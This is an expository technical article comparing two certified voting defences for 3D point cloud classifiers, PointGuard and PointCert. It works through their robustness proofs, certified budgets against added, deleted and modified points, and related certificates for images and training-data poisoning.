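# Certifying point cloud classifiers by voting: random subsampling and hashed partitioning compared

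## What does it mean to certify a classifier against changed points?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object. Depth cameras and lidar scanners produce point clouds, and driverless cars, grasping robots and augmented-reality software need to identify the objects they show, such as chairs, pedestrians and parked cars. The program that labels each cloud is called a point cloud classifier and is nowadays a neural network. An attacker who adds, deletes or moves a few well-chosen points can often make it output the wrong label. For a given cloud, a certified defence outputs a label and a number, with a proof that changing at most that many points cannot change the label.

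Two such defences work by voting. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many small random subsets of a cloud's points and takes the most common label. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does the same, but assigns points to subsets with a hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates.

### Point clouds and base classifiers

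Each point is a triple of coordinates, sometimes with colour values attached. The points have no order, so the same 1,024 points in a different sequence are the same cloud, and one cloud can have more points than another. A photograph, by contrast, has its pixels in a grid of a set size. Researchers usually test classifiers on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories such as airplane, bottle and sofa. They sample 1,024, 2,048 or 10,000 points from each object, depending on the paper.

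Both voting methods use an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, to label each subset of points. The base classifier is usually PointNet or DGCNN. PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues introduced in *PointNet* (2016), passes each point separately through the same small network, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so the order of the points has no effect. DGCNN, from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes those links at every layer.

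Because PointNet keeps only the largest values, most points may contribute nothing to its output. Qi and colleagues proved that a limited set of "critical points" determines the output. They offered this as a reason to expect robustness, since losing any of the other points changes nothing, but an attacker can also target the critical points.

### Three ways to change a cloud

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, used it that way. Their attack only deletes points. After they removed 32 critical points from a 2,048-point cloud of a man, PointNet labelled him a plant. Earlier tests had deleted points at random, which does much less damage, so they made these networks look more robust than they are.

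In an addition attack, the attacker inserts new points and keeps all the original ones. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) placed compact clusters of 32 points near objects of 1,024 points, and adjusted the clusters to make PointNet output a wrong label chosen in advance. This succeeded in 78.8% of attempts with one cluster, 98.2% with two and 99.3% with three.

Modification means replacing points, in practice mostly by moving them. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) searched jointly for which points to move and where to put them, penalizing the number moved. Their attack fooled PointNet on 89% of ModelNet40 objects while moving an average of 36 of 1,024 points. About half of the points it selected were critical points, although the search started from a random choice. A mixed attack combines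 all three operations.

Many defences come without proofs, and researchers are still answering new attacks with new defences. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, ran eleven attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40, and without any defence its accuracy averaged 6.0%. Removing statistical outliers, a standard clean-up, restored accuracy to 80.9% under simple point addition, but only to 16.7% under an attack that hides its changes in geometrically intricate parts of the surface. Their own defence, a small network that learns to nudge each point back to where it belongs, averaged 84.7%. *Topo-ADV* (2026) introduced a kind of attack not among those eleven, which changes a cloud's topology (roughly, its holes and connected pieces), and PointNet labelled an airplane a piano. The nudging network might undo that attack too, but no number of tests on other attacks can prove that it would.

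### Counting changed points

A proof about "at most r changed points" needs a rule for counting them, and both voting papers use the same one. Write P for the original cloud, P′ for the attacked one, and vertical bars for the number of points. The perturbation size is

max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

or in words, the larger cloud's point count minus the number of points that the two clouds share.

Suppose an attacker deletes 10 points from a cloud of 1,000 and adds 10 elsewhere. The original and perturbed clouds each have 1,000 points and share 990, so the perturbation size is 10. It is not 20 because the attacker could have produced the same cloud by moving 10 points, which counts as 10 modifications, and the classifier receives only the finished cloud. More generally, if an attacker deletes *d* points and adds *a* new ones, the perturbation size is the larger of *d* and *a*. Deleting 10 and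 adding 4 therefore also counts as 10.

Perturbation size doesn't depend on how far points move. A point that moves by a millimetre drops out of the shared set and counts as much as one that lands across the room. A guarantee in these terms is therefore very strong in one way, because it holds wherever the attacker puts the r points. But it is weak against an attack that shifts every point imperceptibly, because the perturbation size is then n, the number of points in the cloud, and no useful guarantee covers that many changes. Such attacks are common. *Less Is More* (2025) notes that attacks which shift coordinates typically move most or all of the points, and when Kim and colleagues reran the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, it moved 967 of the 1,024 points.

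The certified budget of a cloud is the largest perturbation size for which the method proves that the predicted label stays the same. Both papers call it the "certified perturbation size". It varies from cloud to cloud, and an easily classified airplane may have a much larger budget than an ambiguous table. A large budget is no evidence that the label is correct, since a classifier that outputs "sofa" for every input has an unlimited budget.

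Certified accuracy at r is the share of test clouds that the method labels correctly with a certified budget of at least r. For example, if a method labels four of five test clouds correctly, with budgets of 0, 4, 12 and 20, and mislabels the fifth, with a budget of 40, its certified accuracy is 80% at r = 0, where only correctness matters, and 40% at r = 10.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose certified accuracy at r = 10 is 40%, and someone attacks every test cloud with a perturbation size of at most 10. The clouds that make up the 40% keep their correct labels, whatever the attack was, because that is what the proof covers. Some of the other clouds may survive as well. They may have budgets just short of 10, or the attacker may simply not be very good. Accuracy under attack is then 40% or more, which makes certified accuracy a lower bound, and one that applies equally to attacks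 that nobody has invented yet. (For PointGuard the bound holds with high probability and not with certainty, since the method estimates its vote shares from a sample.)

Accuracy under one known attack, by contrast, can overstate a classifier's robustness. If a classifier scores 70% against a particular attack, its accuracy against the worst possible attack of the same size is at most 70%, but we can't tell how much lower it might be. For example, when Xiang and colleagues tested DGCNN on clouds whose points they had shifted to fool PointNet, only 1.9% of the attacks worked. When Kim and colleagues attacked DGCNN directly, they succeeded on 62% of objects, moving 107 points on average.

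Charts like those in the PointGuard paper compare the certified accuracy of a defence with the measured accuracy of an undefended network. The defence's curve is a lower bound on its accuracy against a worst-case attacker, while the network's curve is an upper bound. If the defence's curve is higher, the defence is better against such an attacker, but if it is lower, the comparison is inconclusive. It is lower in the PointGuard experiments with deletion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak deletion attacks, which is plausible, but the curves can't prove it.

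### Why the certificate for images does not carry over

Image classifiers had a standard certificate before point clouds had any. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, classify many noisy copies, and output the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. They proved that the output stays the same for every change to the input whose overall length (the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes) is less than

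R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Measuring the length of a change requires subtracting the old input from the new one, so both must have the same number of coordinates. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. Adding a point raises that to 3,075 and deleting one lowers it to 3,069, so the subtraction is undefined in both cases. Modification keeps the number the same, because each moved point can take the slot of the one it replaced. Gaussian noise can therefore certify a point cloud classifier only against modification.

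Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, go further and claim that smoothing cannot reliably certify point clouds at all, because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or which ones a clean-up step discards. That seems too strong, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the base classifier. It applies no matter how erratically neighbour searches and clean-up steps behave, provided they run after the noise is added.

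Even for modification, the guarantee is a distance, R, whereas the voting methods certify a number of points. Liu and colleagues convert the distance into a number of points. Let λ be the largest distance between any two positions a point may occupy. An attacker who moves r points can move each by at most λ, so the squared length of the whole change is at most rλ². The guarantee covers the attack as long as rλ² is below R², so the certified number of points is R²/λ², rounded down.

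For ModelNet40 they take the space to be a cube with sides of length 2. Its diagonal is λ = 2√3, so λ² = 12, and certifying a single moved point takes a radius of about 3.46. They use σ = 0.5, N = 10,000 noisy copies, and an error probability α (the chance that the certificate states too large a budget) of 0.0001. In the best case, all 10,000 copies get the same label. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a unanimous sample only shows p_A to be at least α^(1/N), which here is about 0.99908. With p_B at most 1 − p_A, the radius is 0.5 × 3.11, or about 1.56. Squaring this and dividing by 12 gives 0.2 points, which rounds down to zero.

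So the certified count is zero for every cloud in the test set, however good the network is. Confining the attacker to a ball of radius 1 instead of the cube reduces λ to 2, but the result is 0.6, which still rounds down to zero. More copies hardly help, because the radius grows so slowly with N. In the cube, certifying one point at σ = 0.5 would take more than four trillion unanimous votes. More noise would in principle certify one point, but σ would have to exceed 1.1 in a cube only 2 wide, which would obscure most of the airplane's shape.

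A radius of 1.56 from smoothing covers an attack that moves all 2,048 points by about 0.03 each, which is the kind of attack that a count of changed points handles worst. However, the radius doesn't cover moving a single point an arbitrary distance.

### Voting on subsets

PointGuard and PointCert measure an attack directly by the number of points it changes. Suppose the base classifier labels 100 small subsets of a cloud separately, and 80 are labeled chair, 15 sofa and 5 something else. An attacker then changes a few points, which affects 20 of the subsets. The other 80 contain the same points as before, so their labels cannot change. In the worst case, all 20 affected votes switch from chair to sofa, and chair still wins by 60 to 35.

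That argument holds wherever the attacker put the points, however clever the attack was, and whatever the base classifier does with a tampered subset, because it counts every affected subset as lost. A proof only has to limit how many subsets r changed points can reach. That limit depends on how the method forms the subsets, since random subsampling can put the same point into many of them, while hashing puts it into exactly one.

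## How does random subsampling produce a certificate?

PointGuard draws k points at random, without replacement, from a cloud of n points and labels this subset with the base classifier. It repeats this for N independent draws and outputs the most common label. Liu and colleagues use k = 16 by default, for clouds of 2,048 points, so each subset holds less than 1% of the cloud. A network trained on whole objects does badly on such sparse subsets, so they train the base classifier on random subsets instead of full clouds, drawing one for each cloud in a training batch.

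Better training leads to larger vote margins, but the proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier was trained. It treats the classifier as a black box that labels each subset, and it uses only the vote shares.

The running example is a cloud of n = 10,000 points, with k = 25 points in each subset. The base classifier labels 80% of the subsets chair, 10% sofa, and the remaining 10% with 38 other labels. The budgets for this cloud are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

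### Every subset gets a vote

The theorem is about an idealized vote in which every possible subset of k points contributes one vote. A cloud of n points has C(n,k) such subsets. For 25 points out of 10,000 this is about 6 × 10^74, too many to classify, so PointGuard estimates the result from a sample. The proof is easier to follow if we first assume we know the exact result.

The label probability p_i is the share of all C(n,k) subsets that the base classifier labels i, which is also the probability that one randomly drawn subset gets that label. The vote margin is g = p_y − p_e, where y is the winning label and e is the runner-up. In the example, g is 0.70.

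Now an attacker changes the cloud. Say the attacked cloud has t points, of which s also belong to the original. If the perturbation size is r, then s = max(n,t) − r, which is just the definition of perturbation size rearranged. Every subset that could come from either cloud belongs to exactly one of these groups:

- Original-only subsets contain at least one point that the attacker removed. There are C(n,k) − C(s,k) of them, and they drop out of the election.
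- Attack-only subsets contain at least one point that the attacker put in. There are C(t,k) − C(s,k) of them, and they are new voters.
- Shared subsets consist entirely of points that the attacker left alone. There are C(s,k) of them, and they vote as before, because the base classifier receives exactly the same points.

A modified point counts as one removed point and one new point, so modification produces both original-only and attack-only subsets.

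### The worst possible base classifier

The number of votes for chair after the attack depends on which subsets the base classifier originally labeled chair and how it labels the new ones. We only know that chair had 80% of the votes and sofa had 10%, so for the proof we have to find the arrangement of votes that is worst for chair and still fits those two numbers.

Liu and colleagues' proof for PointGuard uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Suppose an observation came from one of two known distributions and we want to decide which. According to the lemma, the best test at a given false-alarm rate picks the observations most probable under one distribution relative to the other. In the proof, one distribution is over random subsets of the original cloud and the other is over random subsets of the attacked cloud. The subsets labelled chair make up 80% of the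 original distribution, and we want to know how little of the attacked distribution they could make up. By the lemma, that share is smallest when the subsets labelled chair are the ones with the highest ratios of original to attacked probability.

That ratio takes only three values. It is infinite for original-only subsets, since they cannot come from the attacked cloud, and zero for attack-only subsets. Each shared subset has probability 1/C(n,k) under the original cloud and 1/C(t,k) under the attacked one, so its ratio is C(t,k)/C(n,k).

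In the worst case, every original-only subset had voted chair, and the remaining chair votes come from shared subsets. The lemma also gives an upper bound on sofa's share after the attack. That share is largest if every attack-only subset votes sofa and all of sofa's original votes come from shared subsets, so the attack removes none of them.

The rest is arithmetic. Measure both quantities as fractions of the original number of subsets:

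lost = 1 − C(s,k)/C(n,k)

new = (C(t,k) − C(s,k))/C(n,k)

Chair still wins if p_y − lost is greater than p_e + new, or equivalently if lost + new < g. Written out in full, the condition is

C(t,k)/C(n,k) − 2·C(s,k)/C(n,k) + 1 < g

and the certified budget is the largest r for which this holds at every possible t, from n − r to n + r. The attacked cloud may have more or fewer subsets than the original, but that rescales the percentages for chair and sofa equally, so it can't affect which of them is ahead.

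Counting lost and new votes gives the same condition without the lemma, and a proof of that kind already existed for inputs of a fixed size. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k random pixels of an image, blank out the rest, and take a vote over many such selections. A changed pixel can alter a vote only if it is among the k that remain. So no label's share of the vote can change by more than the fraction of selections that include a changed pixel, and the proof is a few lines long. When they kept 45 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, their median certificate covered 8 changed pixels. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, rederived the result with the Neyman-Pearson lemma and proved that nobody can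 improve on it without knowing more about the base classifier. PointGuard's condition for modified points is the same as theirs for pixels. Liu and colleagues added the case where t differs from n, which cannot arise with pixels.

### Modification, deletion and addition

For an attacker who uses only one operation, the condition simplifies. Write q = C(n−r,k)/C(n,k) for the share of original subsets that avoid r given points. It is a product of k factors,

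q = (1 − r/n) · (1 − r/(n−1)) · … · (1 − r/(n−k+1))

one for each point drawn.

| Attack | Lost votes | New votes | Condition | Budget in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 1 − q | 1 − q | 1 − q < g/2 | 170 |
| Deletion | 1 − q | none | 1 − q < g | 469 |
| Addition | none | C(n+r,k)/C(n,k) − 1 | C(n+r,k)/C(n,k) − 1 < g | 214 |

With 170 modified points, q is about 0.651, so 34.9% of the subsets contain at least one of them. In the worst case, chair falls from 80% to 45.1% and sofa rises from 10% to 44.9%, so chair still wins narrowly. With 171 modified points, chair has 44.9% and sofa 45.1% in the worst case.

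Deletion is much less dangerous because it creates no new subsets. Deleting 469 points removes almost 70% of the subsets. Even if all of those were votes for chair, chair keeps slightly more than 10% of the original total, against sofa's 10%. Chair still wins, with 33.4% of the remaining subsets to sofa's 33.3%.

The budget for addition is less than half that for deletion, although addition removes no votes and both conditions have the same g on the right. As an attacker deletes more points, more of the subsets that contain the next point are already gone because they also contained an earlier one, so the number of lost votes grows more slowly than in proportion to r. The number of new votes grows faster than in proportion to r, because each added point can also form subsets with all the points added before it.

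Even if every subset votes chair, so that g = 1, certifying against modification requires q to stay above one half, which caps the budget in the example at 273 points. Deletion has no such cap in this case, because an attacker can delete points until only 25 are left, and the one remaining subset of 25 points still votes chair.

### Why mixing the operations doesn't help the attacker

The budget against a mixed attack, in which the attacker can add, delete and modify points, always equals the modification budget in the table, even though the attacker has more options.

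Suppose the attacker deletes d points and adds a points, and let r be the larger of d and a. If d = r and a < r, the attack destroys as many chair votes as modifying r points would but creates fewer sofa votes, so it is weaker than modifying r points.

The case where a = r and d is smaller is less obvious, because sparing an original point has two opposing effects. Subsets made up of the spared point and k − 1 other untouched points survive, which is bad for the attacker, but the spared point can also combine with added points to form new attack-only subsets, each of which votes for sofa. If more than half of the possible choices of k − 1 companions from the rest of the attacked cloud avoid all the added points, the attacker loses more votes than it gains by sparing the point.

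If r is within the modification budget, then 1 − q < g/2. Since g is at most 1, q is above one half, so more than half of all groups of k points avoid the r changed ones. An even larger share of groups of k − 1 points avoids them, and each further point the attacker spares enlarges the untouched pool. The worst case is therefore that the attacker spares none, which leaves the point count at n and amounts to r modifications.

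Liu and colleagues state the mixed case as a maximum over all t between n − r and n + r, but by this argument checking t = n is enough.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

In practice, the exact vote shares are unknown, so the algorithm classifies N random subsets, 10,000 by default, and uses the results to compute a lower bound on the winner's share p_y and an upper bound on the runner-up's share p_e. If both bounds are correct, they can only understate the margin between the two classes. A smaller margin never gives a larger budget, so the certificate still holds.

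Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 subsets in the sample vote chair and 1,000 vote sofa. The bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. Chair's lower bound is the smallest true share at which a count of 8,000 or more would still have at least some chosen small probability. Sofa's upper bound is the largest true share at which a count of 1,000 or fewer would still have that probability. If N_i is the number of votes for label i, c the number of labels and α the error probability, the bounds are

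lower bound on p_y = Beta(α/c; N_y, N − N_y + 1)

upper bound on p_i = Beta(1 − α/c; N_i + 1, N − N_i)

where Beta(x; u, v) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters u and v has a fraction x of its probability. PointGuard takes this procedure from Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. Liu and colleagues print the upper bound with the parameters N_i and N − N_i + 1, which belong to a lower bound. This looks like a slip, and in the example it would move the bound by only about 0.0001. Since p_e also can't exceed 1 minus the lower bound on p_y, the algorithm uses whichever upper limit is smaller.

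α is divided by c (the Bonferroni correction) because all the bounds must hold at once. With 40 labels, 40 bounds could fail, and the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of their separate chances. Dividing α by 2 is not enough, even though only chair and sofa enter the margin, because the same sample also determined which two labels to compare. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in which dividing by 2 makes the error rate higher than promised. They propose drawing a small preliminary sample, using it to merge the unpopular labels into one group, and then dividing α by the number of groups. They designed this for problems with as many as 1,000 labels. In the chair and sofa example, it would divide α by 3 instead of 40 and add only one or two modified points to the certificate.

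With α = 0.0001, each of the 40 bounds may fail with probability 0.0000025. The lower bound for chair is then about 0.781 and the upper bound for sofa is about 0.114, so the margin falls from 0.70 to about 0.67. The budgets become about 160 modified points, 206 added points or 430 deleted points. Using sampled estimates reduces the modification budget by roughly 6%.

When the vote is close to unanimous, estimating p_y from a sample can reduce the deletion budget far more than the modification budget. If all 10,000 sampled subsets vote chair, the lower bound on p_y is still only 0.9987, because 0.13% of all possible subsets might vote for something else without appearing in the sample. An attacker could in principle delete points until those subsets made up half of the ones remaining. The deletion budget is therefore about 2,100 points, compared with 9,975 for a truly unanimous vote. The modification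 budget falls only from 273 to 272.

Clopper-Pearson bounds are also slightly more cautious than they need to be. Vote counts are whole numbers, so for most true shares the method fails less often than α allows. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes this excess caution by adding a random number to the calculation, and proves that no valid bound can do better. The improvement is worth less than one vote, so with 10,000 votes it makes almost no difference to a label that has 80% of them, but it matters more when the vote is close to unanimous.

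If the lower bound on p_y isn't above the upper bound on p_e, PointGuard abstains and outputs neither a label nor a budget. This would happen if chair had 4,100 votes and sofa had 3,900, since chair's lower bound would be about 0.39 and sofa's upper bound about 0.41. An abstention never matches the correct label, so it counts as an error in certified accuracy.

Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the largest r that satisfies the condition. No closed formula gives this value, but a binary search can find it because lost and new votes both increase with r. The search tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. For 10,000 points, this takes about 14 steps of simple arithmetic and no further classifications.

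The theorem guarantees who wins the full election on the attacked cloud, but anyone who runs PointGuard on that cloud will again count only a sample of the votes. After 170 modifications, chair might lead by only 45.1% to 44.9%, and 10,000 fresh votes could easily put sofa in front or lead to an abstention. Levine and Feizi note the same limitation in their certificate for images.

### The budget is tight if nothing is known about the base classifier

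Liu and colleagues show that no proof using only the vote shares could certify 171 modified points in the example. For any r above the certified budget, they construct a base classifier that fits the known bounds on the vote shares. With that classifier, the original label loses or ties on some attacked cloud of perturbation size at most r.

In the example, the construction starts from the 171 points that the attacker will modify and the 171 that will replace them. The base classifier outputs chair for every subset that contains at least one of the points to be modified, and for enough other subsets to bring chair up to 80%. It outputs sofa for every subset that contains a replacement point, and for enough subsets that the attack doesn't affect to give sofa its original 10%. This classifier produces exactly the observed vote before the attack, but sofa wins afterward. A proof that uses only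 the vote shares must hold for every classifier with the same shares, so it can't certify 171 points for any of them.

The theorem has two further conditions, which ensure that such a classifier can exist. The bounds for the top two labels must add up to at most 1, and the bounds for all the labels must add up to at least 1, so that every subset can have a label. Both conditions hold in the example.

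A real network probably wouldn't behave like this. A subset of 25 points with one replacement still has 24 ordinary points from a chair, and a network trained on random subsets will presumably often label it chair. The attacker would also have to find points that had appeared only in subsets labeled chair. PointGuard's true resistance is therefore probably higher than its certificate, but the theorem doesn't show by how much. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, using knowledge of the base classifier to improve the certificate.

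### The earlier certificate for bagging

Much of this proof comes from work on a different attack. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) study an attacker who changes the training examples but not the test input. Bagging is an old technique that trains many models, each on a random sample of the training set, and combines their predictions by vote. A training example corresponds to a point, and a trained model to a labelled subset. Perturbation size is defined the same way, for training sets instead of clouds.

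The mathematical difference is that bagging samples with replacement, so the same example can turn up twice in one sample. Each of the k draws then avoids the r changed examples independently, with probability 1 − r/n, and q is simply (1 − r/n)^k. This can be solved for r directly. Against modification, for instance, the budget is the largest whole number below

n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/k))

Liu and colleagues describe the change in sampling as a significant technical difference in the derivation, but it has little effect on the result for large clouds. With n = 10,000, k = 25 and exact vote shares of 80% and 10%, the bagging formulas give 170 modifications, 214 additions and 470 deletions, which is only one deletion more than sampling without replacement gives. Drawing without replacement still makes sense for point clouds, because PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature, so a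 duplicate point would add nothing.

Jia and colleagues also found that their certified accuracy was the same for modification attacks and mixed attacks. They attribute this to a modification being a deletion plus an insertion. That explains why modification is a stronger attack than either operation alone, but it doesn't rule out a mixture that is stronger still. Their appendix fills this gap by proving that keeping the size at n is the attacker's best choice whenever r is at most n · (1 − (1/2)^(1/(k−1))). No certified budget can exceed that threshold, for the same reason as in PointGuard.

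Bagging has to train a new model for each vote, whereas PointGuard trains a single network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on 100 examples each and certified 91.1% accuracy against an attacker who changes 100 training examples. They reused the same networks for all 10,000 test images, so they had to divide α among the images as well as the labels. PointGuard draws new subsets for every cloud, so its α applies to each cloud separately, but it has to run the network N times per cloud.

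## How does hashed partitioning produce a certificate?

PointCert splits a cloud into m disjoint subsets, and each subset gets one vote. Since m is only a few hundred, the base classifier can label every subset, so the vote count is exact rather than estimated from a sample. The proof is shorter than PointGuard's because it only requires counting how many subsets the attacker's points can enter or leave.

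The example is the same chair, with n = 10,000 points. Zhang and colleagues use m = 400 subsets by default, so each has 25 points on average, the same number as in each random subset in the PointGuard example. The base classifier labels 320 of the subsets chair and 40 sofa, and spreads the other 40 across the remaining labels. The vote shares are again 80%, 10% and 10%.

### From coordinates to votes

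PointCert writes each point's coordinates as text and joins them into one string, so a point at (0.12, −0.40, 0.93) becomes "0.12-0.400.93". If the points have colours, the string includes those values too. PointCert then applies MD5, a hash function that outputs a whole number between 0 and 2^128 − 1. Changing a single digit of the string gives an unrelated number.

PointCert divides this number by m, and the remainder is the number of the point's subset. MD5 values have up to 39 digits, but to use a shorter number as an example, if the value were 1,234,567 and m were 400, the remainder would be 167 and the point would go into subset 167.

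Once every point has a subset, the base classifier labels each non-empty subset, and the most common label becomes the prediction. With 400 subsets, a cloud of 10,000 points will almost never leave any empty, but a cloud of 1,024 points would leave about 31 empty.

If two labels tie, the one with the lower number in a fixed list wins. Voting schemes usually break ties at random, but then the same cloud could get different labels on different runs, which would make it hard to prove a guarantee that holds with certainty.

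### Why the hash uses coordinates and not list positions

A point's subset can't depend on its position in the list, because a cloud's points have no order. Numbering the points from 1 to 10,000 and assigning them to the 400 subsets in rotation, with points 1 and 401 both going to the first, would be simpler and would make the subsets exactly equal in size. But an attacker could then change every subset by shuffling the list, which counts as a perturbation of size zero, so the certificate would fail.

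Sorting the points before dealing them out would make shuffling harmless, but wouldn't help against insertion. If the attacker adds a point that sorts into the middle of the list, every point after it moves by one place. Each of the 400 subsets then keeps the first half of its old points and gets the second half of its neighbour's, so one added point changes every subset.

If a point's subset depends only on its own coordinates, an untouched point stays in the same subset whatever happens to the rest of the cloud. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) states the same requirement for training examples, which it hashes into subsets to protect a classifier against tampered training data. Changing, adding or reordering other examples must not affect which subset an example goes to. The method sorts examples and assigns them to subsets in turn only when the attacker can change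 the labels of training images but not the images themselves, because the sorted order of the images is then fixed.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) also hashes training examples one by one, to defend against attackers who reorder them. Hashing alone puts exact copies of an example in the same subset, which can make that subset much larger than the others. The paper therefore hashes each copy together with its copy number, so that the third copy can land in a different subset from the first. PointCert doesn't need this because it treats a cloud as a set, in which a second copy of a point adds nothing.

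Calculations on the whole cloud can cause the same trouble as list positions. Suppose a program rescales each cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1 before hashing it. An attacker who adds one point far from the object changes the scale, so all the coordinates change and nearly every point moves to a new subset. The certificate then covers only attacks that happen after the rescaling. Rescaling each subset separately, after the split, avoids the problem. Levine and Feizi fixed a similar problem in a published training procedure that they reused. The procedure normalized every subset of images with constants computed from the entire training set, so they computed separate constants for each subset.

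### Two factors of two

Adding or deleting a point changes one subset. Modifying a point can change two, because moving it by even a millimetre gives it an unrelated hash value, which usually puts it in a different subset. The impact factor τ, the most subsets that one changed point can alter, is therefore 1 for addition and deletion and 2 for modification.

The impact factor for modification would be 1 if points had permanent IDs. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses hashed voting to classify graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges), and one version hashes each node's ID. Changing a node's features doesn't change its ID, so the node stays in the same subset and can spoil only one vote. But a point in a cloud is identified only by its coordinates (and perhaps its colour), so moving it is the same as deleting it and adding a different one.

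Suppose the attacker changes r points. At most τr subsets change, and the rest contain the same points, so their votes stay the same. Let M_y and M_l be the original numbers of votes for the winning label y and another label l. In the worst case, all τr altered subsets had voted for y and now vote for l. That leaves M_y − τr votes for y and M_l + τr for l, so the gap shrinks by 2τr.

Label y still wins if

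M_y − τr ≥ M_l + τr + b_l

where b_l is the tie correction. It is 1 if l has a lower number than y, since y would then lose a tie and needs a lead of at least one vote, and 0 otherwise. Solving for r gives the certified budget:

(M_y − max(M_l + b_l)) / 2τ, rounded down

where the maximum is over all the labels other than y. The 2 in the denominator is there because each switched vote counts twice, and τ because a moved point can alter two subsets. For modification, the lead is therefore divided by four.

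The certificate for hashed partitioning covers as many deleted points as added points, unlike PointGuard's, where deleting a point only removes votes. A hashed subset that loses one of its 25 points still votes with the other 24, and its vote may switch to sofa. A subset stops voting only if it loses its last point, which narrows the vote gap by at most one.

### The budgets for the chair

If the labels are in alphabetical order, chair comes before sofa and wins a tie between them, so the tie correction for sofa is 0. The lead is 320 − 40 = 280 votes.

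| Attack | Impact factor | Budget | Worst case at the budget | Worst case with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 140 | 180 to 180, chair wins the tie | 179 to 181, sofa wins |
| Deletion | 1 | 140 | 180 to 180, chair wins the tie | 179 to 181, sofa wins |
| Modification | 2 | 70 | 180 to 180, chair wins the tie | 178 to 182, sofa wins |

If sofa came first in the list, the budgets would be 139 added points, 139 deleted points or 69 modified points. Even if all 400 subsets vote chair, the budgets can't exceed 200, 200 and 100.

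The budget for a mixed attack is also 70. Deleting *d* points and adding *a* changes at most *d* + *a* subsets, which is never more than 2r because r is the larger of *d* and *a*. An impact factor of 2 is therefore enough for every mixture.

When an attack adds and deletes unequal numbers of points, though, the proof can cover perturbation sizes above the budget of 70. For example, deleting 30 points and adding 110 has perturbation size 110 but alters at most 140 subsets, so chair still wins. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses this finer count for hashed training sets, summing the insertions, the deletions and twice the modifications. PointCert reports a single number for mixed attacks because it measures them by perturbation size, and the worst attack of a given size adds as many points as it deletes.

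### Why nobody can certify the 141st point

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their budget, like PointGuard's, is tight, meaning that the votes alone can't justify a larger one. They again construct a base classifier that fits the observed votes, and an attack that exceeds the budget by one point and changes the winner.

In the example, this classifier labels 320 subsets chair and 40 sofa before the attack, just as the real one does. The attacker adds one point to each of 141 subsets labeled chair. The constructed classifier labels all of these enlarged subsets sofa, and sofa wins by 181 to 179. In a modification attack, the attacker moves 71 points, each from one chair subset to another, so that 142 different subsets change. They all switch to sofa, which wins by 182 to 178.

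As with PointGuard, a real network is probably more robust than its certificate guarantees, since a single extra point among about 25 would have to change the label from chair to sofa in all 141 cases. This is more plausible than it may sound, because in PointNet one extreme point in a small subset could supply many of the largest feature values, which determine the label.

### Uneven subsets lower the budget

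The theorem holds for any hash function. A hash that sent every point to the same subset would still give a valid certificate, but the budget would be zero because there would be only one vote. A good hash spreads the points evenly, which tends to increase the winner's lead.

Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a simpler hash, which averages a point's coordinates, reads the first four digits of the average as a whole number, and takes the remainder modulo m. Certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was higher with MD5. They attribute this to MD5 producing subsets of more similar size, since a base classifier is more likely to mislabel a subset with few points.

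Subsets of unequal size lead to more wrong votes overall than equal ones would, because a classifier usually gains less from each extra point than from the one before. Going from 25 points to 15 therefore lowers accuracy more than going from 25 to 35 raises it.

Levine and Feizi made this argument for training examples and tested it in the special case where sorting is safe. They divided the MNIST training images into 1,200 subsets and trained a network on each. When they dealt out sorted images to make the subsets equal in size, the networks' average accuracy was 80.8%, and half of the test images had a budget of at least 485 changed labels. With hashed subsets, average accuracy was 78.6% and the median budget was 460. With 3,000 subsets, the gap widened, with a median budget of 645 for sorting and 606 for hashing. The differences were tiny on harder image collections, so uneven subsets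 seem to do only modest harm as long as the hash is reasonable.

Even MD5 doesn't make the subsets equal in size, because it scatters the points as if at random. With 10,000 points and 400 subsets, the sizes have a standard deviation of about 5, and roughly 96% of the subsets have between 15 and 35 points. Making the sizes exactly equal would require moving some points according to how full the subsets are, and then adding one point could push others into different subsets.

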